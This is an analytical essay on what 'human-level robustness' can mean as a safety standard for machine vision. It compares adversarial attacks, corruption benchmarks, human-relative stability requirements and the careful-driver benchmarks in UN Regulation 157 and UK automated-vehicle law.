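# Is Human-Level Robustness a Coherent Safety Standard When Human Perception Can Also Be Fooled?

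## What robustness means, and four ways to read "human-level"

In machine vision, robustness is how well a system keeps giving the right output when its input changes, whether by chance, as with fog or a dirty lens, or because an attacker is trying to make the system fail. Most vision systems in use are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that developers tune by training the program on labelled pictures. These networks now do as well as people or better on the usual tests of sorting photographs into categories, but they have a weakness that people do not obviously share. In 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to compute small changes that people often don't notice but that make a network mislabel a picture, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025).

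That contrast made people an obvious benchmark. An engineer who has to specify how robust a system must be can require it to see at least as reliably as a person does. But "human-level robustness" has at least four meanings in the research and the law, and a system can satisfy one of them while failing another.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a system misjudges it. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, give the usual formal version. Write f for the network, x for a picture and y for its correct label. The network gets the original right, so f(x) = y. The attacker then adds a change d, which holds one number for every pixel value in the picture, such that

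f(x + d) ≠ y, while ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because the attacker picks a wrong label t beforehand and needs f(x + d) = t. Wichmann and Geirhos demonstrate targeted attacks on a photograph of bananas. They changed each pixel value by at most 1% of its full range and got ResNet-50, a widely used network, to label the picture a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile, depending on which d they added.

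Under this definition, an adversarial example must cause a mistake, but the change need not be invisible and the resulting answer need not differ from what people would say. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) insist on both points in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, because either requirement would rule out adversarial examples for people by definition. A person cannot depart from human judgement, and someone who reports seeing something different because of a change has, in some sense, seen that change. Some tasks have a right answer whatever people think, such as deciding whether a number is prime, an example Elsayed and colleagues give and one that hurried people probably do badly. For photographs, they took the label people gave to the unaltered picture and assumed that it stays correct after a small change. However, an attack sometimes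 produces an invalid adversarial image, one that no longer shows its original class to human viewers, and researchers disagree about who should then decide the right answer.

### How large is a small change?

Researchers mostly use two norms to measure the size of a change to an image. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The same change can look small under one norm and large under the other.

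CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Each is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, so a picture consists of D = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The customary L-infinity budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. If every value moves by at most e, then the squared changes add up to at most D × e², and therefore

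L2 size of the change ≤ e × √D = (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74.

If only one pixel in the picture changes, from black to white, its three values each change by 1, so the L2 size of the change is √3, or about 1.73. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses this figure as a reference point for its experiments. A single white pixel and a faint pattern over the whole photograph are therefore nearly the same size by the L2 norm, but the pixel's L-infinity size is 1, about 32 times the budget.

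So a value of ε means little unless one knows the norm and the size of the picture. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy is lost in gaining robustness, draws on the public leaderboard RobustBench, where the CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. The L2 budget is less than a third of the 1.74 L2 change that the L-infinity budget permits. Spread evenly over the picture, it would move each value by only about 2.3/255, although an attacker could also concentrate it in one corner. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of ordinary photographs, the L-infinity budget is only 4/255, but it permits a larger L2 change. Networks usually take these pictures at 224 by 224 pixels, so D = 150,528 and the same formula gives an L2 change of about 6.1.

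Neither norm measures what a person would notice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that a norm bound describes what an attacker may do and is not a complete theory of which pictures look alike.

### What the attacker knows

The budget is part of a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker's knowledge makes the largest difference here. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network's internal workings and can use it to compute the gradient, which measures how much the network's error would change if each pixel value rose slightly. The common method, projected gradient descent, starts from a small random change, nudges every pixel value in the direction that raises the error, trims back anything that exceeds the budget, and repeats the last two steps. Few real attackers know this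 much about their target, but according to NIST, the purpose of white-box testing is to find out how a system performs in the worst case.

An attacker without such access can use a transfer attack, which means computing the change on one system and then trying it on another. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) sets out a strict form in which the attacker knows everything about a surrogate network but nothing about the target's parameters, and sends the target no trial pictures while preparing the attack. Other attackers do send trial pictures and learn from the answers. A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of safety, since someone who knew the target better might have succeeded. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker knew and could do, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns against comparing such rates across threat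 models.

The best-tested defence is adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images so that it resists such attacks. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum, over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε, of L(f(x + d), y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and L for its error on one picture. The inner problem is to find the most damaging change within the budget. The outer problem is to adjust the parameters so that the error stays low even under that change. We call a network trained this way a robust network and any other a standard network.

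The protection is partial and takes a lot of computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a training step takes about nine times the usual computation when each picture first undergoes a ten-step attack. Its best network classified 74% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack at 8/255, a record at the time, on a task where the best networks get almost every clean picture right. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four robust networks, the strongest of which scored 79.7% on clean ImageNet pictures and 62.3% under attack at 4/255. "Robust" in these results means stable against changes within one norm bound and does not cover other changes. Wichmann and Geirhos note that adversarially trained networks do particularly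 badly on rotated or low-contrast pictures.

### Images that are hard, ambiguous or illusory

People misjudge pictures too. Wichmann and Geirhos rightly object to calling every picture that fools people adversarial, because the term is used for several different things.

Some images are merely hard to classify. The dataset called "Natural Adversarial Examples" has a misleading name, because it collects difficult photographs that nobody altered to cause errors. Other images are ambiguous, such as the drawing that looks like a rabbit or a duck. An observer who gives either answer has made no error. In a visual illusion, what people perceive differs systematically from what is physically there. In the Kanizsa triangle, a few notched discs make viewers see the edges of a triangle that nobody drew.

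Unlike all of these, an adversarial example can be made on demand. An attacker can start with almost any picture that a standard network classifies correctly and alter it to push the network towards almost any wrong label. The Kanizsa effect needs a particular arrangement of shapes, and no one can add it to a photograph of bananas to make people see a crocodile. If tiny changes could fool people this generally, Wichmann and Geirhos would accept them as a new type of illusion, but whether any such changes exist is disputed.

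The distinction affects what "people can be fooled" implies for a safety standard. Hard images lower the average human score that a machine has to match. Ambiguous images should probably be left out of the test. To compare people with machines when someone is trying to cause an error, we need evidence about deliberate changes.

### Equal accuracy, or equal resistance to attack

On the most common reading, a machine has human-level robustness if it identifies as many corrupted pictures correctly as people do, on average. A corruption is a change that no attacker chose, such as blur, frost or noise. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase in this sense. Networks trained on pictures from across the web may already have been trained on the usual corruptions, so the paper introduces six that rarely occur anywhere. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and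 another slices it into bent vertical lines. Nineteen people in a dark laboratory saw each picture for two and a half seconds and picked one of 16 categories, for 11,400 trials in all. The best of 58 networks matched or beat the best human observers. It led by a wide margin when stickers or geometric shapes covered part of the object, but people did better than every network on the vertical lines at their strongest setting.

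Li and colleagues conclude that reaching human-level robustness in classification is no longer the main challenge for the best networks. Their evidence supports this conclusion for average accuracy under corruption, but provides no evidence about robustness to attackers, because the experiment didn't include any.

On a stricter reading, "human-level" means that a network resists attack as well as a person does when the attacker has the same budget and the same knowledge of the target. Many people probably mean this when they say that networks are fragile and human vision is not. It is very hard to test, because a white-box attack requires the target's parameters and gradients, and no one can read these off a brain. Wichmann and Geirhos add that human answers vary from one showing to the next and depend on what the person saw before. Researchers therefore rely on transfer, testing whether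 attacks computed on networks also affect people. Elsayed and colleagues, for example, computed image changes against ten networks together and then showed the resulting pictures to people.

An experiment by Guo and colleagues gives some idea of how much the missing access matters, because it came closer than any other study here to attacking a brain directly. They recorded from electrodes in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. They fitted a network to predict the responses, computed attacks on that network, showed the attacked pictures to the monkey, and used the new recordings to improve the fit. They repeated this cycle over six days. At an L2 budget of 1, the disturbance they could cause in the neurons' responses grew 2.7 times between the second day and the last, probably because they had a better model of their target,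 since the budget had stayed the same. Guo and colleagues therefore treat even their final figure as a lower bound on how sensitive the neurons are.

The same reasoning applies to experiments on people. If volunteers keep 95% of their accuracy under a transfer attack, that result is an upper bound on their robustness, because a better-informed attacker might have reduced their accuracy further. A white-box attack on a network is a more severe test. A network that does as well under a white-box attack as people do under a transfer attack is therefore at least as robust as they are, provided the testers attacked it competently. If the network does worse, it may be less robust, or the attacker may have known too little about the brain to fool people as effectively. Testing people and networks with the same transfer attack is fairer, but it leaves people's worst-case performance unknown.

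### Stability where people are stable, or equal harm

People can also serve as a standard without comparing their scores with a machine's. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that if a change to a picture does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the machine's either. Their experiments with about 2,000 participants estimate how much an image can change before people's judgements do, which is called the human-tolerated range. The machine's decisions must then stay the same throughout that range.

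Hu and colleagues measure the change to a picture on a scale where 0 means no visible loss of quality and values near 1 mean a severe one. For artificial frost, they require that a machine's accuracy not fall as long as the change is at or below 0.84. They also require consistency, meaning that frost up to 0.91 should not reduce the share of pictures that keep the label the machine first gave them, right or wrong. These are large, plainly visible changes, unlike the faint patterns that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows. The accuracy requirement is based on the machine's own performance on the original pictures, and people are used to set the 0.84 limit. Beyond that limit, the machine doesn't have to maintain any level of accuracy, even if it could do better.

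The last reading concerns consequences rather than pictures. A machine is human-level if it causes no more harm than a person doing the same job. UK law on automated driving uses a version of this standard. *Statement of safety principles* (2024), section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, requires the Secretary of State to set out principles meant to ensure that authorised self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

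Researchers can measure harm on the road. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crash involvements per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Crash counts reflect the whole car and its surroundings, so they omit a camera error if another part of the system prevents the collision.

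### One stop-sign reader under all four

An invented example shows how the readings can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a company sells a camera unit that reads stop signs, and a laboratory tests the unit and a group of people on the same pictures, with these results.

| Pictures | People correct | Sign reader correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 99% |
| Light frost | 99% | 92% |
| Heavy frost | 61% | 80% |
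| Average of the two frost sets | 80% | 86% |

The unit's average accuracy under corruption is better than human, at 86% against 80%. But it fails the stability requirement, because light frost lowers its accuracy by seven points and doesn't change people's answers. Its advantage comes entirely from heavy frost, where people also struggle. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on the weather and on how drivers behave when they can't read a sign, and neither score measures those things.

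Next the laboratory runs a white-box attack on the unit at 8/255, and accuracy drops to 20%. The human volunteers, who see pictures from the best available transfer attack, stay at 97%. A better attack of the same size seems very unlikely to bring people down to 20%, but the laboratory has not ruled this out, because it never tested the volunteers with a white-box attack. A good score at 8/255 also would not have covered every attack on a stop sign. NIST describes researchers who fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on real signs. A white sticker on a dark part of a sign leaves most of the picture unchanged but changes some pixel values by far more than 8/255, so it falls outside that budget.

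Finally, the company installs the unit in a car that carries a map of stop signs and slows down at any junction where the camera and map disagree. Over a year, the car crashes less often than human drivers on the same roads, so it meets the standard of equal harm even though the unit failed the stability test. A car with the same unit but no map could fail the standard. If nobody attacked the car that year, its crash record also contains no evidence of what an attack would do.

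## The case for holding machine vision to what people can see

The invented sign reader failed the stability test because light frost lowered its accuracy by seven points but did not lower people's. Engineers who favour such a test start from the fact that nobody can write down what a stop sign looks like in every photograph that might contain one. Berry's *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* points out that "return only images that contain stop signs" is a clear instruction, but no known set of rules picks out all of those images and no others. Pedestrians are even harder to specify because, as *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) notes, people don't agree on what counts as one. Developers instead train the program on labelled examples, which leaves the safety engineer with no written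 requirement to test it against.

Berry proposes accepting what people do as correct, while watching for bias. People already read road signs, and society tolerates the accidents their mistakes cause. They also seem to cope well in poor conditions. In *AVROBUSTBENCH* (2025), 30 volunteers recognised about 89% of 30 videos with both picture and sound corrupted at the highest setting. An engineer can therefore measure how well people do a task and make that the pass mark. Berry suggests measuring recall, the share of pictures with stop signs that someone finds, and precision, the share of the pictures they pick that really have one. A machine should equal or beat people on both, or else a life-critical task should stay with people. Berry guesses that people reach about 99% on each for stop signs, but says this needs testing.

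How strictly to apply the pass mark depends on the job. Berry imagines a program that searches 1,000 pictures, 200 of which contain stop signs. It returns 400 pictures, 190 of which contain stop signs, so its recall is 95% and its precision 47.5%. That may be good enough for collecting training pictures, since a person can remove the 210 mistakes by checking 400 pictures instead of 1,000. In a car, the same precision would mean braking repeatedly for signs that aren't there.

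Recall and precision measure performance on one set of pictures, but they don't specify what should happen when the weather changes. In 2020, Hu and colleagues added noise to a street scene. The noise was faint enough to be invisible to people by a standard formula. YOLO v4, a widely used object detector, then reported an ordinary sign as a traffic light and found a car it had missed before. A person would have seen the same street both times. In 2022, Hu and colleagues proposed that changes which don't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the machine's. Under that rule, both changes in the detector's output are failures of stability, even though the second corrected an error.

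### Measuring change as people see it

To apply that rule, an engineer has to know how much a picture has changed for a human viewer. The settings of the software that alters the picture don't measure this well, because the same increase in brightness can reveal a car in a dark photograph and wash one out in a bright photograph. Simple pixel distances don't track what people see very well either.

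Hu and colleagues use two existing formulas for image quality instead. The visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR) estimates whether people can see a change at all, and it is infinite when they can't. Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. It is 1 for a perfect copy, close to 0 when almost nothing is left, and above 1 if the change has improved the picture. For an original picture x and an altered version x′, the visual change is

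Δv(x, x′) = 0, if VSNR is infinite or VIF is above 1;

Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′), otherwise.

Invisible changes and improvements therefore both count as no change. VIF predicts how people would rate a picture's quality, and Hu and colleagues chose it because it had come closest to human ratings in earlier comparisons. It works for blur, noise, frost and changes of brightness or colour, but not for changes of geometry, such as a rotated sign.

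### Two requirements and their thresholds

The first requirement is correctness-preservation. Write t_c for the largest visual change that leaves people's accuracy intact. The machine passes if

accuracy on altered pictures with Δv ≤ t_c is at least accuracy on the originals.

The second, prediction-preservation, concerns consistency. Here t_p is the largest change that leaves people's answers as stable as before, and δ is a very small change, set so that only the mildest 5% of the altered pictures fall within it. The machine passes if

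the share of labels it keeps when Δv ≤ t_p is at least the share it keeps when Δv ≤ δ.

The comparison is with barely altered pictures rather than identical ones because a machine normally gives the same label to the same picture twice. Using identical pictures would therefore set the pass mark at 100%, which might be out of reach. A company can check this second requirement without knowing the right answers, so it can use unlabelled pictures from its own cameras.

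A machine can meet one requirement and fail the other. In a small example from Hu and colleagues, ResNet-50 labels three photographs and six brightened versions. It gets a third of each group right, so brightening hasn't lowered its accuracy and it meets the first requirement. It fails the second because it kept its original label on all three slightly brightened pictures but on only five of the six overall.

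The thresholds come from about 2,000 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, then a noise pattern replaced it, and the participant chose "car" or "not car". The short exposure and the noise limit how much further the brain can process the picture, which the group considers fairer to the networks. The researchers made 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs for each of eight alterations. Five people judged each picture, for a total of 80,000 judgements, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

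The researchers then sorted the pairs by visual change, fitted a smooth curve to people's accuracy, and defined t_c as the point where the curve fell below their accuracy on the originals by more than chance would explain. They found t_p in the same way, using the share of answers that did not change.

| Alteration | Accuracy limit (t_c) | Consistency limit (t_p) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
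| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift of red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(A worked example in the same paper puts the brightness limits slightly lower, at 0.80 and 0.86.)

For frost, the tester needs one set of pictures covering every degree of frost up to 0.84 to check accuracy, and another going up to 0.91 to check consistency. The limits vary widely between alterations, which is a good argument for collecting human data. People still recognised cars when blur had removed nearly all the information that VIF measures, but colour jitter began to mislead them about halfway up the scale. A single limit for every alteration would be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others.

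The limits are less exact than their two decimal places suggest. They mark where a drop became statistically detectable, so a smaller experiment would probably have detected it only at greater distortion, making the standard for machines stricter. The limits seem stable for pictures of the same kind. When Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis on random subsets of 60% of the pictures, the curves were statistically indistinguishable. But the limits don't carry over to other kinds of picture. With the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs, both limits for frost fell to 0.61.

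### How 13 networks did

None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise shows how the test works. The researchers drew 200 batches of 50 pictures, altered each picture at random within the human-tolerated range, and found that accuracy fell by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. To pass, the drop plus 1.645 standard deviations must be zero or less. Here it was

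0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 ≈ 1.45 points,

so the network failed.

That test is demanding, because even a network whose measured accuracy did not change would usually fail it, having no margin to cover sampling error. On ImageNet photographs, the failures were small. Frost lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 99.57% to 99.07%, and no network lost much more than half a point under any alteration. Deciding whether a picture contains a car is an easy task for these networks. For frost, three of them met the consistency requirement on the average figures, though without the required confidence. Accuracy losses on CIFAR-10 were larger, between 0.8 and 8 points.

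The requirements may be more useful for finding particular weaknesses than for judging a network overall. One CIFAR-10 network ranked second of seven for accuracy under JPEG compression on an established benchmark, but last for prediction-preservation, meaning that its answers changed more than those of the other networks.

### Matching people and surpassing them

The 2022 requirements stop at the edge of the human-tolerated range. The same group's next study covers the whole scale from Δv = 0 to Δv = 1 and has separate scores for matching people and for surpassing them. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, collected answers from 7,718 participants on 14 corruptions, again with a fifth of a second per picture but now with 16 categories to choose from. For each corruption they drew one curve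 of accuracy against visual change for people, h(v), and one for each network, m(v). The two scores compare areas under these curves:

HMRI = 1 − (area by which h lies above m) / (total area under h)

MRSI = (area by which m lies above h) / (total area under m)

The human-relative model robustness index (HMRI) is 1 only if the machine does at least as well as people at every degree of image change. The model robustness superiority index (MRSI) is above 0 if the machine does better than people at one or more degrees of change.

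Suppose that, for the sign reader in the earlier example, light frost covers the lower half of the scale and heavy frost the upper half. People's average accuracy is 0.80 and the unit's is 0.86. In light frost, people lead by 7 points over half the scale, an area of 0.035, so HMRI = 1 − 0.035/0.80 ≈ 0.96. In heavy frost, the unit leads by 19 points over the other half, an area of 0.095, so MRSI = 0.095/0.86 ≈ 0.11. In an ordinary average, the unit's gain in heavy frost would offset its loss in light frost. HMRI counts only the loss, which suits a safety requirement better because drivers meet light frost more often.

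Shen and colleagues tested 21 networks, and none matched people's accuracy over the whole range of visual change (Δv). The gap was largest for blur. Under Gaussian noise, three networks were at least as consistent as people at every degree of change. They were also more accurate than people once Δv passed 0.85, where human accuracy was falling quickly. The researchers argue that earlier tests understated people's lead because they used only five preset strengths per corruption. For the nine corruptions shared with ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark, those presets reach between 33% and 59% of the scale of visual change.

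*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026), a study of fog, supports the point about range. It tested five small vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Their accuracy varied by only 2.2 points across ImageNet-C's five fog settings, which correspond to typical visibilities of 110 to 55 metres. Over a physically realistic range of fog, accuracy varied by 55.4 points and fell as low as chance. A manufacturer who tested only the ImageNet-C settings could easily conclude that fog was no problem.

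Human experiments cost money, but Shen and colleagues found a way to run fewer of them. Four kinds of noise affected people in statistically the same way, as did five kinds of blur, so one set of human data can serve for a whole family. The networks still need testing on each kind separately, because they handled heavy uniform noise better than heavy Gaussian noise. The gap between networks and people also seems partly fixable. After the researchers retrained a standard ResNet-50 on roughly 12,000 pictures, its HMRI for accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.69 under frost and from 0.57 to 0.77 under glass blur.

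### Where machines stand against people now

The finding that no network matches people seems to conflict with LAION-C, the test of six unusual corruptions in which the best network beat the best human observers. The scores that Li and colleagues report, averaged over all corruptions and strengths, are not close:

| Viewer | Accuracy on LAION-C |
|---|---|
| Best network (an EVA model) | 67.5% |
| Best human observer | 55.2% |
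| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% |
| Average human observer | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% |

The conflict probably comes from differences in the networks, the corruptions and the scoring. Viewing time can't explain it, because Li and colleagues gave people two and a half seconds per picture, more than ten times as long as Shen and colleagues did, which should have helped the people. An average allows a large lead on one corruption to offset a deficit on another, and on the mosaic pictures the best human still scored 58.0% against 53.6% for the highest-scoring network. In the sticker pictures, where the networks led by a wide margin, the stickers covered between 66% and 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the networks were using the background. That is a legitimate way to get a high score, but it is less reassuring as a way to detect pedestrians, who may be standing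 somewhere pedestrians don't usually stand.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) graded 65 combinations of distortion type and strength by how far human accuracy fell below its level on undistorted pictures. The combinations came from an existing dataset, with four participants for each. Networks usually beat people when the distortion was slight or absent. People often did better under heavy blur, and their accuracy varied less across types of distortion. Both findings fit Shen and colleagues' results, although the vision-language models in the comparison, CLIP and BLIP, are several years old.

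Few studies compare people with the newest models on corrupted pictures. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tested 23 open models on twelve kinds of video corruption. An obstructed glass surface reduced accuracy the most for all 23, and defocus came second for 22. These losses are relative to each model's own score on clean video, so they show that blur still harms performance but not whether people would do better. *GestaltBench* (2026) tested people too, on pictures where the viewer has to combine local cues into a hidden whole. On a set of 60 questions, two participants averaged 66.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 18.3%. Two people is a very small sample and these pictures aren't corrupted, but a gap that large is a reason not to generalise from LAION-C to everything that people can see.

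The best classifiers currently outperform people on average across many image corruptions, but people's performance varies less from one corruption to the next. A company that wanted to call its system "human-level" could therefore choose a test the system would pass. The requirements of Hu and colleagues make this harder because they fix the range of each alteration in advance.

### Averages, omissions and the reply that it is a minimum

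Taken literally, the rule covers adversarial examples, since a faint pattern that doesn't change a person's answer shouldn't change the machine's either. The accompanying test is much weaker, because it draws frost or noise at random and averages the results. For Gaussian noise, it used 10,000 random patterns. An attacker searches for the one pattern that does the most damage, and random sampling will almost never find it. A network could therefore pass all of these requirements and still fail under a white-box attack at 8/255. Hu and colleagues say they aim at typical cases, not corner cases, and Shen and colleagues say they measure average performance.

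The average can also hide failures that no attacker caused. If frost made a machine miss every sign of one rare type but slightly improved its accuracy on common ones, the average could stay the same.

The choice of alterations leaves further gaps. Hu and colleagues used a checklist of hazards to choose eight alterations from two software collections. Their 2020 paper lists cases they could not yet handle, such as a pedestrian who changes clothes or a shadow that covers part of an object. People cope with both easily, so the test omits cases that the rule covers. The group has since begun work on choosing alterations from descriptions of hazardous situations.

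A machine can also be stable for a bad reason. One that answered "not a car" to every picture would keep all its labels and lose no accuracy, so it would meet both requirements. Real models show a milder version of this. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blurred pictures in seven steps and found many questions on which a model's answer never changed. In one dataset, the strongest blur cut overall accuracy from 92.7% to 56.8%, but accuracy on the questions with unchanged answers was still 93.3%. The study concludes that on such questions the models weren't fully using the detail that the blur removed. Often they don't need it, but a model can meet the prediction-preservation requirement either by recognizing what is in the blurred picture or by barely using the picture at all. The requirements therefore need a separate minimum for ordinary accuracy, and the 2020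 paper does list performance as its own requirement.

Another objection is that the rule requires nothing in heavy frost, or anywhere else that people fail, even if the picture still holds enough information to recognise the car. Li and colleagues show how much information people can leave unused. They trained one network on LAION-C's own corruptions, and its accuracy on pictures cut into bent vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, while the best human scored 55.3%. They acknowledge that training on the test corruptions does not measure robustness, but the result proves that the objects were still recognisable in principle.

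A manufacturer who fits a worse camera faces an easier requirement, because people tolerate less frost on low-resolution pictures and the limit drops from 0.84 to 0.61. The fifth-of-a-second exposure probably lowers the limit too. A driver can usually look at a sign for longer than that, and would then cope with more frost than people did in the experiment.

The group replies that human performance sets a minimum. In 2020 Hu and colleagues wrote that it may not be feasible to specify fully what a perception system should do, and offered human performance as a way to specify "a subset of the minimal expected input-output behaviour". The 2022 paper likewise requires stability "at least" within the human-tolerated range. A regulator could still demand more, and a machine earns credit on MRSI for going beyond that range.

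This is a good answer to the complaint about heavy frost, because a floor doesn't stop anyone from exceeding it, but it is a weaker answer to the problem of averages. The failures that averages hide occur within the range of alterations people tolerate, where the rule already requires the machine to be stable, and the test doesn't detect them. To enforce the floor as stated, a tester would have to keep the human limits and search within them for the most harmful alteration.

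## The careful human driver as a safety benchmark

Vehicle law already uses human performance as a minimum standard for machines, but it compares driving rather than the labelling of photographs. The standard is an imaginary driver who is always careful and competent. Someone therefore has to decide how that driver would behave, and one United Nations regulation specifies this in seconds and metres.

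### The model driver in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane at up to 130 km/h. It applies to roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. A person stays in the driver's seat and takes over when the system signals. While driving, the system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

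An annex offers two simulated drivers as guidance on which crashes are preventable. If the simulated driver would avoid a crash, the machine should too. The first model follows a fixed timetable in a cut-in, where a car from the next lane moves in front.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| The other car strays far enough to attract attention | 0.375 m from the centre of its lane |
| The driver perceives a risk | 0.4 s later |
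| The driver starts to brake | 0.75 s after that |
| Braking reaches full strength | 0.6 s after that, at 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²) |

This driver can brake but not steer, and brakes for a cut-in only when the cars are less than two seconds from colliding at their current speeds.

Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h and another, doing 40 km/h in the next lane, starts to cut in. The gap closes at 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres per second. From the moment the other car strays far enough to attract attention, the model driver uses up this much of the gap:

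before braking starts: 5.56 × (0.4 + 0.75) ≈ 6.4 m

while braking builds up: ≈ 2.9 m

at full braking, until the speeds match: ≈ 0.7 m

total: ≈ 10 m

With a gap of 12 metres, the model driver avoids the crash, so it counts as preventable. If the gap is 8 metres and the other car is already in the way, the model driver hits it while going about 18 km/h faster, which makes the crash unpreventable by human standards. Under the annex, machines are still expected to prevent some crashes that the model driver can't, and the main text requires the system to avoid any collision that it can avoid safely.

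The main text also has its own formula for cut-ins. The system must avoid the collision if

time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The clock starts when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, and the car must have been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds by then. In the example, the limit is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. If the other car is 1.8 metres wide and moves sideways at 1 metre per second out of a 3.5-metre lane, the model driver's 10-metre gap has shrunk to about 5.7 metres at that moment. The formula is therefore slightly stricter than the model driver for this quick cut-in. For a slow one it can be more lenient.

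The second simulated driver anticipates collisions. It brakes gently (up to 4 m/s²) when a risk is building and harder (up to 6 m/s²) when a collision is close.

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) were the first to test either model on real emergencies. They used 38 near-crashes recorded by cameras and radar in volunteers' cars during a large American study, and replaced each driver's evasive braking with the models' responses. The first model reacted in 34 of the events. It braked later than the real driver in 27 of those, and its median delay across all 34 was half a second. It crashed in three events where the real driver had not. The second model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events, once for a car that was still two lanes away.

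The comparison somewhat favours the people, since the researchers chose events in which the driver avoided a crash and was not distracted. But only three of the original 685 events were crashes, and two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, so Olleja and colleagues doubt that the group was more careful than average. The first model's weakness is its fixed delay. All three of its crashes involved a car moving sideways quickly, which people probably react to sooner than the model does. A machine approved against this model could crash where ordinary drivers don't. The second model could make the standard too strict, because it may avoid a crash by braking for a small movement that even a careful person would ignore.

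### Average, careful and ideal drivers

A careful driver is a much stricter benchmark than an average one. In a hypothetical road network, careful drivers cover 90% of the miles and have one crash per million miles. Drunk, tired or distracted drivers cover the other 10% and have 21 crashes per million miles. The average is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 21 = 3 crashes per million miles. A machine with two crashes per million miles would crash a third less often than the average driver but twice as often as a careful one.

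UK law addresses both comparisons. Besides its test of careful and competent drivers, the *Statement of safety principles* section of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The invented machine would probably achieve this second aim if it replaced average drivers, but it would fail the careful-driver test. The Act doesn't specify reaction times or braking forces, and ministers are still working out what the standard means in practice. They took evidence in summer 2025 and consulted on a draft in 2026 through the UK government's *Automated Vehicles* paper. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed legislation.

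Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has built a stricter reference driver for its own tests, called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict". This driver is never drunk or tired and never looks away from the danger. Unlike Regulation 157's first model, NIEON has a response time that varies with the situation. It starts to react as evidence builds up that another road user is doing something unexpected, so it responds faster to a sudden swerve than to a slow drift.

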